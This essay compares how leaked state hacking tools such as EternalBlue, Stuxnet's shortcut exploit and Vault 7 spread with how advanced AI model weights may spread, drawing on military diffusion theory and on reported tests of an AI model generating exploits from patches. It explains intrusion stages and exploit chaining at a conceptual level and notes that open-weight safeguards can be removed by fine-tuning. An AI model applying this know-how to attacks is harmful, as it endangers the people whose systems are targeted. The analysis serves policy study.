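# What the Spread of Offensive Cyber Tools Predicts About the Spread of Advanced AI

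## What hacking tools and AI models have in common, and what the comparison predicts

An offensive cyber tool is software for getting into other people's computers without their permission. Intelligence agencies and armed forces build such tools to spy on rivals, and sometimes to damage their equipment. They try to keep the tools secret but have often failed. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a cache of hacking tools that most observers attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Other people then used one of them, EternalBlue, in two of the most damaging cyberattacks of recent history, according to *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026).

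Advanced AI models, like hacking tools, are files, and this strongly affects who ends up with them. A developer spends heavily to produce the file, and anyone who gets a copy can run it. Governments and AI companies disagree about how long a lead in AI can last and whether secrecy or law can protect it. Much of the spread of hacking tools has already happened, so there is a record to consult.

### How an intrusion works

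Suppose somebody reads the news in Firefox on a Windows laptop. Most web pages contain small JavaScript programs, which a component of Firefox called the JavaScript engine runs. The engine should confine these programs, so that a page can animate a menu but can't read the files on the disk. A mistake in how the engine handles memory may be a vulnerability, a flaw that somebody can use to break a product's security. The definition used by NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weaknesses that people trigger by accident.

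An attacker then builds a web page containing an exploit, which is JavaScript that triggers the mistake in exactly the way that makes the engine run the attacker's own code. One exploit is rarely enough, because browsers also confine the engine in a sandbox and Windows gives the browser few rights. The attacker needs more exploits to escape the sandbox and then take over the core of the operating system. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities.

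Once in control of the laptop, the attacker installs a program that survives a restart and receives commands from a remote server. The exploit is only one of seven stages in Lockheed Martin's model of a cyberattack, which *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes one by one. The attacker studies the target, prepares the weapon, delivers it, exploits the flaw, installs software that persists, opens a channel for commands, and carries out the goal of the operation.

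An exploit kit is a packaged set of exploits that checks each visiting device and picks the exploit that fits. Attackers who buy one do not need to know in advance which devices their visitors will use, or understand how the exploits work.

A patch is the maker's correction. Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, cannot correct a mistake it does not know about, and until it learns of the mistake, the vulnerability is a zero-day. An exploit that relies on such a flaw is also called a zero-day, and NIST defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. Once Mozilla publishes a fix, the flaw becomes an "N-day". Attackers can still exploit it on any machine that has not installed the fix, and it is easier to find because anyone can compare the old code with the new.

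In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how fast an AI model can turn a published fix into a working exploit. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, 18 past fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It produced working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla had published the fix for that flaw 18 days before it released the corrected browser. The test ran on the engine alone, so a real attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox. On the other hand, Firefox downloads its updates automatically and is about as favourable a case as defenders get.

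### How people get hold of an AI model

A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units joined by a very large number of connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the model does its tasks well. RAND, a US research organisation, describes the weights as the parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

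Most people never touch that file. They use hosted access, which means they send requests to a model running on servers the developer controls. The developer can refuse a request, keep a log, close an account, or fix a fault for every user at once. Claude works this way, and models like it, whose weights the developer does not release, are called closed.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can release a model's weights at any time but can never take them back. After release, the developer cannot see who uses the model or for what. It also cannot count on the model's safeguards, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because users can undo them with a little further training.

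Developers can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that some researchers have tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward by itself because it needs a teacher, but it works on closed models, so a developer that offers only hosted access still gives away a little of the ability it is trying to protect.

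### The economics of copying

Building a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The main training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, but copying the finished system only requires a file transfer.

Hacking tools have the same structure at a smaller scale, though nobody can name a typical price. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions estimates for the cost of offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and it found one that had been there for 27 years. Its thousand attempts cost just under $20,000 in total. The attempt that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known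 beforehand which attempt would succeed. The expense is in the search, which anyone who receives the finished exploit can skip.

Such a product is hard to keep to oneself. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Customs officers have no physical object to stop, and each copy can be copied again. Dubber and Lazar point out that even an out-of-control physical weapon runs down for lack of fuel, ammunition and maintenance, while software has no such limit.

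Exploits and model weights are both easy to copy, but an exploit will run on an ordinary computer, while the largest open-weight models need a great deal of computing power and technical expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the most advanced of these models to come mainly from actors with ample resources. A patch can also make an exploit worthless against an updated machine, whereas weights keep working for as long as somebody keeps them and lose value only as better models arrive.

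Until recently the spread of hacking tools was only an analogy for the spread of advanced AI, but in 2026 the two began to overlap in one capability, finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directs it to. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues had not trained it specifically for this, and attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

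A general-purpose model can produce hacking tools, and a person who obtains its weights can use it to make new exploits after patches have stopped the old ones from working, which a leaked exploit does not let its finder do. For other abilities of AI models, such as help with biology, the record of hacking tools is only an analogy and deserves less weight.

### Tool, knowledge and paid use

"The capability has spread" can mean at least three things. People who argue about lead time, the time between one actor getting a capability and another getting its equivalent, often mean different ones.

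The finished tool itself can spread, whether it is an exploit or a file of model weights. Lead time in that case is the time from when the builder has the tool to when the same code or weights turn up with someone else. Investigators can sometimes establish it by comparing code. With an open-weight release, the release date is public, and the developer's lead over everyone with suitable hardware ends that day.

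Knowledge of how to build a tool can spread while the tool itself stays locked up. A second party may find the same vulnerability independently (rediscovery), or a rival company may train a model that does as well on the same tests. The relevant date is when the second party has made its own equivalent. Sometimes very little knowledge is enough. Nolan reports that when the security firm AISLE showed freely downloadable models the sections of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, the models detected several of them. AISLE had a large head start because it already knew where to look, and the hard part is locating a flaw among millions of lines. But one sentence can tell someone where to look.

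Paid use is different because the customer never possesses the tool or model. A customer of a phone-hacking service or a hosted model gets access as soon as the company agrees to sell, and can lose it just as quickly if the company closes the account. Lohn notes that a provider can turn away clients, refuse requests, and keep logs for later investigation, but doubts that this stays practical with many users. Rejected customers may also find a less scrupulous provider.

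Depending on which of the three measures is used, Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview in April 2026 could reasonably have been described as already over, half a year or a year and a half. Only Anthropic had the weights, but several dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, could use the model through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI was reportedly about six months from an equivalent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point*. A security executive who spoke to Nolan cited an estimate by Anthropic's own people that broad availability was six to 18 months away.

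The longest of these answers soon looked doubtful. In June the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) issued a joint warning about AI and cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that these governments no longer believed anyone could confine such abilities to benign actors.

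### Four predictions

If AI models spread as hacking tools have, four things should hold.

1. Builders lose exclusive control of what they build, through theft, leak or sale.
2. Tools pass from the leading states to other states and then to criminals, within months or a few years.
3. Legal controls on transfer slow this spread but do not stop it.
4. Leaders keep an edge all the same, because tools spread faster than the skill to use and renew them.

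The security technologist Bruce Schneier made the first two in *Why It's Important to Publish the NSA Programs* (2013), after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked a large store of the agency's documents. Schneier thought it very unlikely that Snowden was the first contractor to walk out with secrets. He also argued that other governments, academics and hackers were working on the same problems, so even without leaks, "today's NSA secret techniques are tomorrow's PhD theses" and criminals' tools soon afterwards. The legal technology blog Ride the Lightning quotes his estimate that cybercriminals would be using the NSA's methods in three to five years.

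The figure makes the second prediction testable. It would be wrong if criminals typically waited a decade for the tools or never got them. It would also be wrong if the tools did not reach one group after another, which is the more relevant case for AI because an open-weight release becomes available to a foreign ministry and a ransomware gang at the same time.

The third prediction is harder to test, because "slow" implies a comparison with what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe. Law is also more effective against some of the three things that spread than others. It can reach a company that sells tools or hosted access, because the company can be located and has something to lose. It has much less control over a copied file, and the least over an idea that a second researcher has independently.

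Most of the disagreement about AI concerns the fourth. The argument for it is that an exploit covers only some of the seven stages of an attack, and that someone given a tool they lack the skill to replace has nothing left once the flaw is patched. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the firm Aikido Security, told Nolan that smaller models may match Mythos Preview's results, but only with more technical skill, careful prompting and better tooling around them. If so, the advantage stays with whoever has the skilled people.

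One objection is that having a better model may not matter. Lohn observes that it brings no benefit on a task simple enough for a worse one. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), leaders may also have little or no advantage when a field nears its performance ceiling. Whether anyone can then defend against misuse depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence.

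The other objection is that AI models supply the skill that did not spread with earlier hacking tools. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. When Xiao and colleagues moved from Firefox to Windows, the model turned 21 kernel patches into eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system, at about $2,000 each. This seems to me the strongest reason to expect AI to break from the pattern of earlier hacking tools, but it is not conclusive. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and their experiments did not test whether a novice with the model could do those things.

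## What theories of military diffusion lead us to expect

Scholars of war have long asked whether a state that invents a weapon keeps its advantage once others have the weapon too. They call the subject the diffusion of military power, and they have studied it mostly through heavy machines that nobody can copy over a network, such as battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and stealth fighters. Nearly all of them distinguish having a weapon from using it well, but they disagree about what prevents a state that has a weapon from using it well.

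### Money and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on what it costs to acquire and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Adoption capacity is the money, skills and organisation that an actor needs before it can use a technology well.

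Aircraft carriers are expensive and hard to integrate into a navy. The Royal Navy invented them in 1918, but it excelled at fighting with battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed, and most of the world's navies have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons also cost a great deal, but they require little change in an armed force, and even a crude one is powerful, so a state can acquire them gradually. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group loses the members who carry it out, along with their expertise. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both long established, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

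Because a leaked exploit is nearly free, who uses it should depend almost entirely on how potential users are organised. An intelligence service or gang that already breaks into computers can fit a new exploit into its routine, but an army that has never done so must first recruit people for whom it has no career path.

The answer is less clear for AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), written when most AI systems did one task each, argues that software spreads faster than hardware, and that technologies with a commercial market spread faster than purely military ones, as railways did in the 19th century. If armed forces could use commercial AI, many countries would stay close behind the leaders, as several did in steel and chemicals around 1900. If they needed systems of their own, for instance to coordinate a battle or withstand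 enemy hacking, early adopters would keep their lead for longer. Hacking has followed the commercial path so far, since Mythos Preview's skill with exploits came from improvements that Anthropic's ordinary customers also pay for.

The sharpest criticism of the theory concerns how Horowitz tested it. He examined 233 terrorist groups and found that older ones were less likely to adopt suicide bombing, which he took as a sign that age makes organisations rigid. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, pointed out that he had counted each group's age from its founding to 2006, whether or not it still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted a year was therefore recorded as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 had formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when suicide bombing was famous and new groups may have formed to use it. Horowitz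 therefore could not distinguish groups that were unable to adopt the tactic from groups that did not want to. Once Gilli and Gilli added a rough measure of motive, the effect of organisational rigidity was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

Horowitz replied that his theory depends on whether a group formed before or after suicide bombing first appeared in the early 1980s. He also criticised Gilli and Gilli's measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles in the enemy's army, because suicide bombers mostly hit static targets such as police stations. That is a fair complaint about the measure, but it does not resolve the confusion between groups that could not adopt the tactic and groups that did not want to. Gilli and Gilli accept that organisation matters for military innovations in general, and have made that argument about drones.

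### Why stolen designs are not enough

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2018) argued that weapons have become so much more complex since the late 19th century that copying them is now harder than it used to be, despite globalisation and better communications. Many scholars had assumed that rising states could catch up cheaply by copying the leader. Gilli and Gilli compared Germany's race to match British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters.

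The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes Andrea and Mauro Gilli's account of how Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and reached some fifty terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs. But designs leave out much of what the builders know. Much of this knowledge is tacit, held in the experience of thousands of people and never fully written down. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli explains that a slightly wrong diameter in an engine's cooling holes, or too much chloroform in the water that rinses a new weld, can be catastrophic. China spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the decade before 2019, but its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests that year.

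The most common objection from political scientists was that a state with enough political will can find a way to copy a technology. Mauro Gilli answered that some production techniques take years of practice, which political will does not shorten. A better objection is that stealth is an unusual case. Horowitz had already called it an outlier, uniquely difficult to copy among the military technologies of the past few hundred years. The reply is that the case favoured the imitator in every other respect, since China had foreign investment, foreign trade and espionage on an unprecedented scale.

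The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) reports Professor Robert Farley's point that China may trail the United States in stealth but leads everyone else. Theft may put a country well ahead of its neighbours even if it fails to close the gap with the leader. That lead over neighbours matters more than the remaining gap to anyone worried about AI models in the hands of middling states or criminals.

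In a War on the Rocks article on Chinese drones, Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Model weights are written down, and a thief who takes them has the model itself, whereas a thief who takes a fighter's blueprints must still build the fighter. The tacit part is the knowledge of how to train the next model, including what failed in earlier training runs, and it stays with the developer's staff. So the theory gives little reason to think a stolen model will perform worse than the original, but some reason to think the thief will struggle to improve on it.

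Exploits fall somewhere in between. The code is complete, but it has to work on a particular target, and crashing the machine alerts the victim. Gilli and Gilli describe a similar problem with fitting an American component into a Chinese aircraft.

In a brief for the NATO Defense College, Gilli and Gilli also say that the difficulty is greatest for complex platforms, above all ships and aircraft meant for contested environments. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the earlier fear of drones spreading quickly and widely already looked "surreal". Since then, according to the essay *AI and Cheap Weapons*, cheap single-use drones in the war in Ukraine have knocked out a third of the country's electrical grid in a week, although only about 20% of them got through. Gilli may well have been right about sophisticated drones, but the attackers did not need sophisticated ones.

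### What a cyber force needs besides exploits

Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, argues that hacking capabilities spread slowly. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) condenses his book *No Shortcuts* into a list of what a state needs: people, exploits, a toolset, infrastructure and an organisational structure that holds them together.

Smeets ranks people first, and most of those he lists are not hackers. A cyber command needs linguists, analysts who know the target country, lawyers, and staff who choose targets and estimate collateral damage. Sometimes it also needs someone on site. A Dutch mole posing as a mechanic gathered intelligence for Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges and was allegedly the work of the United States and Israel. Infrastructure includes the servers that control an operation and the simulated networks on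 which a team trains and tests. Smeets argues that attacks are not cheap, citing the more than $95,000 that the Russian group Fancy Bear spent on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US election. That is a trivial sum for a state, however.

Smeets plays down the importance of exploits. Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking unit, said publicly that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Flaws that the maker already knows about often work just as well. In December 2016 the Russian group Sandworm cut the power in large parts of Ukraine, and used a known vulnerability in Siemens equipment to get past an electrical substation's protective systems. According to Smeets, makers take an average of 150 days to patch flaws in industrial control systems, and operators may then take a long time to install the patches.

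Smeets supports his claim that all this is hard by pointing out that many states have tried and few do much. More than 40 have publicly set up a military cyber command. Nakayama (2023), in a review of *No Shortcuts*, names only the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples of states that actively conduct operations. But the objection that Gilli and Gilli made to Horowitz also applies here. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets said that the Dutch and German commands need a parliamentary mandate and cannot operate in peacetime. Some commands that seem inactive may therefore be obeying the law. Smeets answers that legal limits and the difficulty of building capability reinforce each other, because a unit that is not allowed to operate has trouble recruiting, training and keeping good people.

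When the interviewer pressed him on WannaCry and NotPetya, the two attacks that used the leaked EternalBlue exploit, Smeets conceded that the damage would probably have spread much less widely without the leak. But he maintained that an exploit is one step in an operation and "not a magic wand", since the attacker must still gain further access, avoid detection and choose what to do inside. That seems right for espionage, or for sabotage aimed at one target. A self-spreading worm needs much less of this work, because the attacker does not care which machines it hits.

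Two other scholars reached similar conclusions from Stuxnet. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argued that turning code into a weapon is so complex that cyber operations add a little to the power of already strong states, contrary to the common belief that the internet favours weak actors. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argued that the costs of attack and defence depend mainly on how skilfully an organisation manages complicated technology. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She attributed the usual success of attackers to poor management by defenders and to attackers' tendency to have simpler goals.

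The obvious objection to both is that Stuxnet is a poor guide to ordinary attacks. Its builders wanted to damage particular machines in a particular building without anybody noticing, and they rehearsed on real centrifuges from Gaddafi's Libya. A ransomware gang wants to lock as many computers as it can. This objection is consistent with Slayton's framework, since she holds that one can assess the balance between offence and defence only for specific organisations and goals. Lohn finds that most scholars lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage, but that they have reached no consensus. The skill argument therefore holds only in part, because the need for skill protects well against precise sabotage but much less well against crude harm.

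Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons are transitory, in that they can cause harm only for a while, and that this benefits great powers. A state with a large programme can replace a tool that has stopped working, while someone who merely found the tool cannot. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* argues that the decay is slower than people assume, because the victim must notice the attack, find the flaw, analyse the weapon and write a patch. In the meantime the attacker can reuse the weapon, and can also design it to be hard to spot. Smeets allows that a weapon's lifespan varies with the type of flaw and the skill of attacker and defender. His own point about known vulnerabilities weakens his argument, though, because second-hand tools are worth having if old flaws in industrial equipment work for months or years after discovery.

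### Invention and broad adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China's technology policy, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which improve many industries at once, give an advantage to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the decades around 1900 because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who carried new machinery into one industry after another. This mattered more than being first to invent the machinery. Horowitz made a related point in 2018 when he compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine and called it an enabler rather than a weapon.

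If Ding is right, a rival who steals a leading model gains less than it seems, because the lasting benefit comes from having thousands of firms and offices that know how to use it. The theory applies little to exploits, because they do not make industries more productive. It also concerns economic power over decades, while a gang that wants to break into hospital networks this year does not need broad adoption. Ding's argument is therefore a reason for a government to worry less about losing its long-run position through a leak, but not a reason to worry less about misuse.

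Even the long-run point depends on AI behaving like earlier general-purpose technologies. If the first country to build a far more general system could lock in its lead, being first would matter a great deal. Horowitz thought it unlikely that anyone would get that far ahead before others caught up. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* was more cautious, and said it was not yet clear whether a country's security gains rise in proportion to how advanced its AI is.

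### An exploit and a model compared

Three differences between an exploit and a model affect how much of this theory applies to AI.

Smeets's argument that transitory weapons favour great powers depends on patches making exploits useless over time. Patches do not have this effect on copied model weights, which become less effective only as newer models appear. How much less effective depends on the target. A bank that uses the latest models to find and fix its own flaws will leave an old model fewer and fewer to discover. A small water utility whose software nobody has updated for years will leave the old model the same openings as before. On this point, AI should spread further than hacking tools have, and its effects should last longer.

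Hardware, by contrast, should slow the spread of the largest models, because they need costly accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing in AI. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that running a finished system takes dramatically less computing power than training it. That is still true, but training has grown so much that running the largest models now takes a lot of computing power too. In his terms, the unit cost has gone up and fewer actors can pay it. Chips also give governments a physical object to control, which exploits never did. The barrier is lower for someone who needs a model only briefly, because people can rent accelerators by the hour. It should therefore hold back a long campaign against thousands of targets more than a search for one exploit.

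The largest difference between an exploit and a capable AI model is range. An exploit works against one product, often only in certain versions, while someone with a capable model can keep making new exploits. This weakens the claim that only a large programme can renew its tools. The Windows exploits that Xiao and colleagues obtained from Mythos Preview were already cheap enough for a criminal with a modest budget and access to such a model.

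AI also changes Smeets's list. He told the podcast Hear This Idea that an AI able to do a mid-level software engineer's work could write malware for a cyber command, and that states with good testing facilities could then operate on a scale that was impossible when he spoke. Models can also replace some of the other staff. Criminals used to steal gigabytes of a company's files that they could not understand, especially when the files were in a language they could not read. Smeets believes that criminals now use AI to find material they can use for extortion, though he admits that hard evidence is missing.

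AI should lower the barrier least for precise sabotage, which depends on things a model cannot supply, such as a set of centrifuges to rehearse on, a mole in the building and a commander who knows what the operation is for. *AI and Cheap Weapons* treats cyber capability as limited almost solely by expertise, which a good enough model provides. That is close to the truth for crude attacks on badly maintained systems. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, but they benefit only once the flaws are fixed on every machine, and Slayton's work suggests that many organisations do this badly.

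### Fast copying and slow use

If a tool is easy to copy, we should expect it to be everywhere soon after it leaks. Adoption capacity theory predicts that few of the actors who have it will do much with it. These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about when actors obtain a tool and the second is about when they use it well. A leak can let everyone obtain a tool sooner while most actors remain many years from using it well.

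The theories still disagree about weak actors with simple aims. If organisation is the bottleneck, existing hackers should be the first to use a leaked tool, and newcomers should follow years later. If possession is the bottleneck, newcomers should appear within weeks. Criminals may also do better than their place in the usual order suggests. Smeets compares ransomware gangs to start-ups, and says that some have money and staff that many state bodies lack. Such a gang has no senior officers committed to older weapons, so on Horowitz's theory it might adopt a new tool before a defence ministry has begun hiring people to use it.

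Horowitz's theory also gives the leaders more reason to worry than Gilli and Gilli's does. If the main obstacle to adopting a weapon is organisational change rather than the weapon's complexity, the inventor can lose its lead, as the Royal Navy did with the carrier, because the strongest incumbent has the most to reorganise. Someone would still have an advantage after the tools had spread, but it might not be the inventor.

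## Leaked state tools traced by investigators: Stuxnet, EternalBlue and Vault 7

Security firms can sometimes find out who first picks up a leaked tool, and how soon, by taking apart the malware they find on customers' machines and comparing it with leaked tools. For a handful of tools, nearly all of them American, this has produced dates accurate to within days. The firms know much less about how the tools changed hands.

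### How investigators link a copy to its source

Itkin and Cohen (2021), of the security firm Check Point, published an unusually detailed comparison of this kind in *The Story of Jian*. They studied Jian, a Windows exploit that Microsoft had attributed to APT31, a hacking group linked to China. The exploit lets an intruder who already has limited access to a computer take full control of it. Itkin and Cohen searched for other files containing the same table of settings and found two from the Shadow Brokers' leak. Both belonged to the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a team that most researchers take to be the NSA's hacking unit.

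Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so a shared vulnerability is weak evidence of copying. Itkin and Cohen therefore compared details that exploiting the flaw did not require. The Equation Group's exploit, EpMe, opened a window named "h", gave its print job the number 5, and named a document with two East Asian characters that make no sense together in Chinese, Korean or Japanese. Jian contained the same values, even though the exploit still worked when Itkin and Cohen changed such details.

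The investigators looked for mistakes in the code to work out who had copied whom. Jian has special handling for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. EpMe, the American version, shared a module with a sister exploit that did work on Windows 2000, so the leftover code makes sense there but would not in a Chinese original. APT31's programmers had also renumbered the Windows service packs but stopped halfway, so one number meant both "invalid" and a real version. They had also left in a message about an "overflow", although the exploit does not involve one.

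Build dates are another clue, because the program that turns source code into a runnable file normally stamps the result with the date. The core of Jian is stamped 27 October 2014 and its outer wrapper 6 May 2015, while the American original dates from 2013 at the latest. Programmers can forge these stamps, so a second record helps. Symantec, another security firm, had one for Longhorn, a group whose tools it had been detecting since 2014. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing CIA files under the name Vault 7, including a list of changes to a program called Fluxwire. Symantec's *Longhorn* compares this list with the firm's own samples of a Longhorn tool. Version 3.0.0 had the same date in both, the dates for the next two versions differed by one day, and those for a fourth differed by 16 days. The CIA list also recorded a switch to a different compiler on 25 February 2015, and Symantec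 had a sample built with the new compiler on that day.

Investigators also examine the attackers' servers and other malware found with a tool. Longhorn made its servers nearly useless as evidence by using a separate address for each target and registering it through a privacy service. The accompanying malware was more useful in the APT31 case. Itkin and Cohen found the wrapper around Jian in many other samples over the years, all from groups linked to China.

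Some of these claims are more certain than others. Somebody almost certainly copied Jian from EpMe, since the only alternative is that both sides copied an unknown third program, and Itkin and Cohen found no sign of one. The evidence that the Equation Group is the NSA is wider. For instance, Schneier on Security's *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* noted that some tool names in the first Shadow Brokers release matched names in the Snowden documents. Attribution to a particular government is the least certain, because it depends on habits, targets and time zones that a careful group could imitate. Symantec does not name countries, according to CBS News.

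### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, contained several separable parts, and criminals took one of them. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found two samples on 17 June 2010, and Krebs on Security (2010) reported the find on 15 July. The worm spread on USB sticks and used a zero-day in the way Windows handles shortcut files, the small files that point to a program or folder. Opening the stick to view its contents was enough to infect the computer. Microsoft published an advisory the next day with steps to reduce the risk, but no patch.

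On 20 July, five days after the first news report, the security firm ESET was already seeing simple worms whose makers were experimenting with shortcut files. Virus Bulletin's *Chim Chymine* (2010) reports that by 23 July ESET had identified a new family that used the flaw to spread. Demonstration code was circulating by then, so the copyists did not need to take Stuxnet apart. ESET's blog, WeLiveSecurity (2010), described them as "bottom feeders seizing on techniques developed by others".

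*LNK Vulnerability* (Sean, 2010), a post for the Finnish security firm F-Secure, listed four families of criminal malware using the Windows shortcut exploit by 26 July. One recorded what victims typed, and another, Zeus, was notorious for stealing bank logins. The criminals had attached their usual programs to the same basic exploit, so F-Secure's software could detect all of them by recognising the exploit. Microsoft released its patch on 2 August, but three of the 20 most common malicious programs that month still depended on the flaw, according to figures from the antivirus firm Kaspersky reported in *Malware Writers Targeted Patched Windows Shortcut Bug in August* (Prince, 2010).

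Criminals had this exploit within days of its becoming public and nearly two weeks before the patch, so Schneier's estimate of three to five years was far too long in this case.

The sabotage code did not set off a similar wave of copies. Symantec's analysts found that it attacked Siemens industrial controllers only if they were driving a large number of frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed. The converters had to be made by one of two companies, one Finnish and one Iranian, and run at the high frequencies that centrifuges need. Someone who wanted to damage a bottling plant would have had to study that plant and write new code, taking little more than the idea from Stuxnet. Sabotage also offered no obvious profit, whereas a program that steals bank logins makes money on almost any computer. When Sandworm's hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid, they used malware written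 for electrical substations rather than a modified Stuxnet.

The fate of the sabotage code fits what Lindsay and Slayton concluded from it about the difficulty of cyber operations.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It needed no action from the user, so a program carrying it could spread between machines by itself. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, but the agency told the company only after learning that it had lost control of the tool.

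The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they offered the Equation Group's tools for auction. On 8 January 2017 they published a file list showing that they had the Eternal exploits. Microsoft cancelled its February patches and on 14 March fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, when anyone who had installed the March update was already protected from it.

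Many machines remained vulnerable. Criminals were probably the first to use the exploit at scale. The security firm Proofpoint found that a gang had been using it since 2 May at the latest, and possibly since 24 April, to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Few victims noticed because the program ran quietly. WannaCry, which began on 12 May, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch, locked the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries, including many British hospitals. NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak.

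The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Both states had experienced hacking units long before the leak, as adoption-capacity theory would predict, but they needed only weeks to put the exploit to use. NotPetya was much better built than WannaCry. A British researcher stopped much of WannaCry on its first day by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. NotPetya got in through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It also collected passwords from infected machines and could use them to enter computers that had been patched against EternalBlue. EternalBlue was one of several ways NotPetya spread, so the leak did not cause all of its damage.

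Nobody has a reliable figure for that damage. Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says both attacks cost billions but doesn't say who made the estimate. Wired journalist Andy Greenberg gave a range of $4 billion to $8 billion for WannaCry. He also reported a White House assessment of more than $10 billion for NotPetya, which Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to him. The losses Greenberg listed for six large companies, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping firm Maersk, total about $2.3 billion. The rest of the $10 billion is an estimate for victims who published no figures. It seems safe to say that NotPetya cost billions, but much less safe to treat the $10 billion figure as a measurement.

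### Copies made before the leak

At least two groups linked to China had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes the first to become known, a group Symantec calls Buckeye. On 31 March 2016 it attacked a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later a school or university in Belgium. It installed a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor that lets an intruder return at will. The Shadow Brokers did not publish DoublePulsar until more than a year later. Symantec could identify the attacker because the intruders had got in with malware that Symantec already linked to Buckeye.

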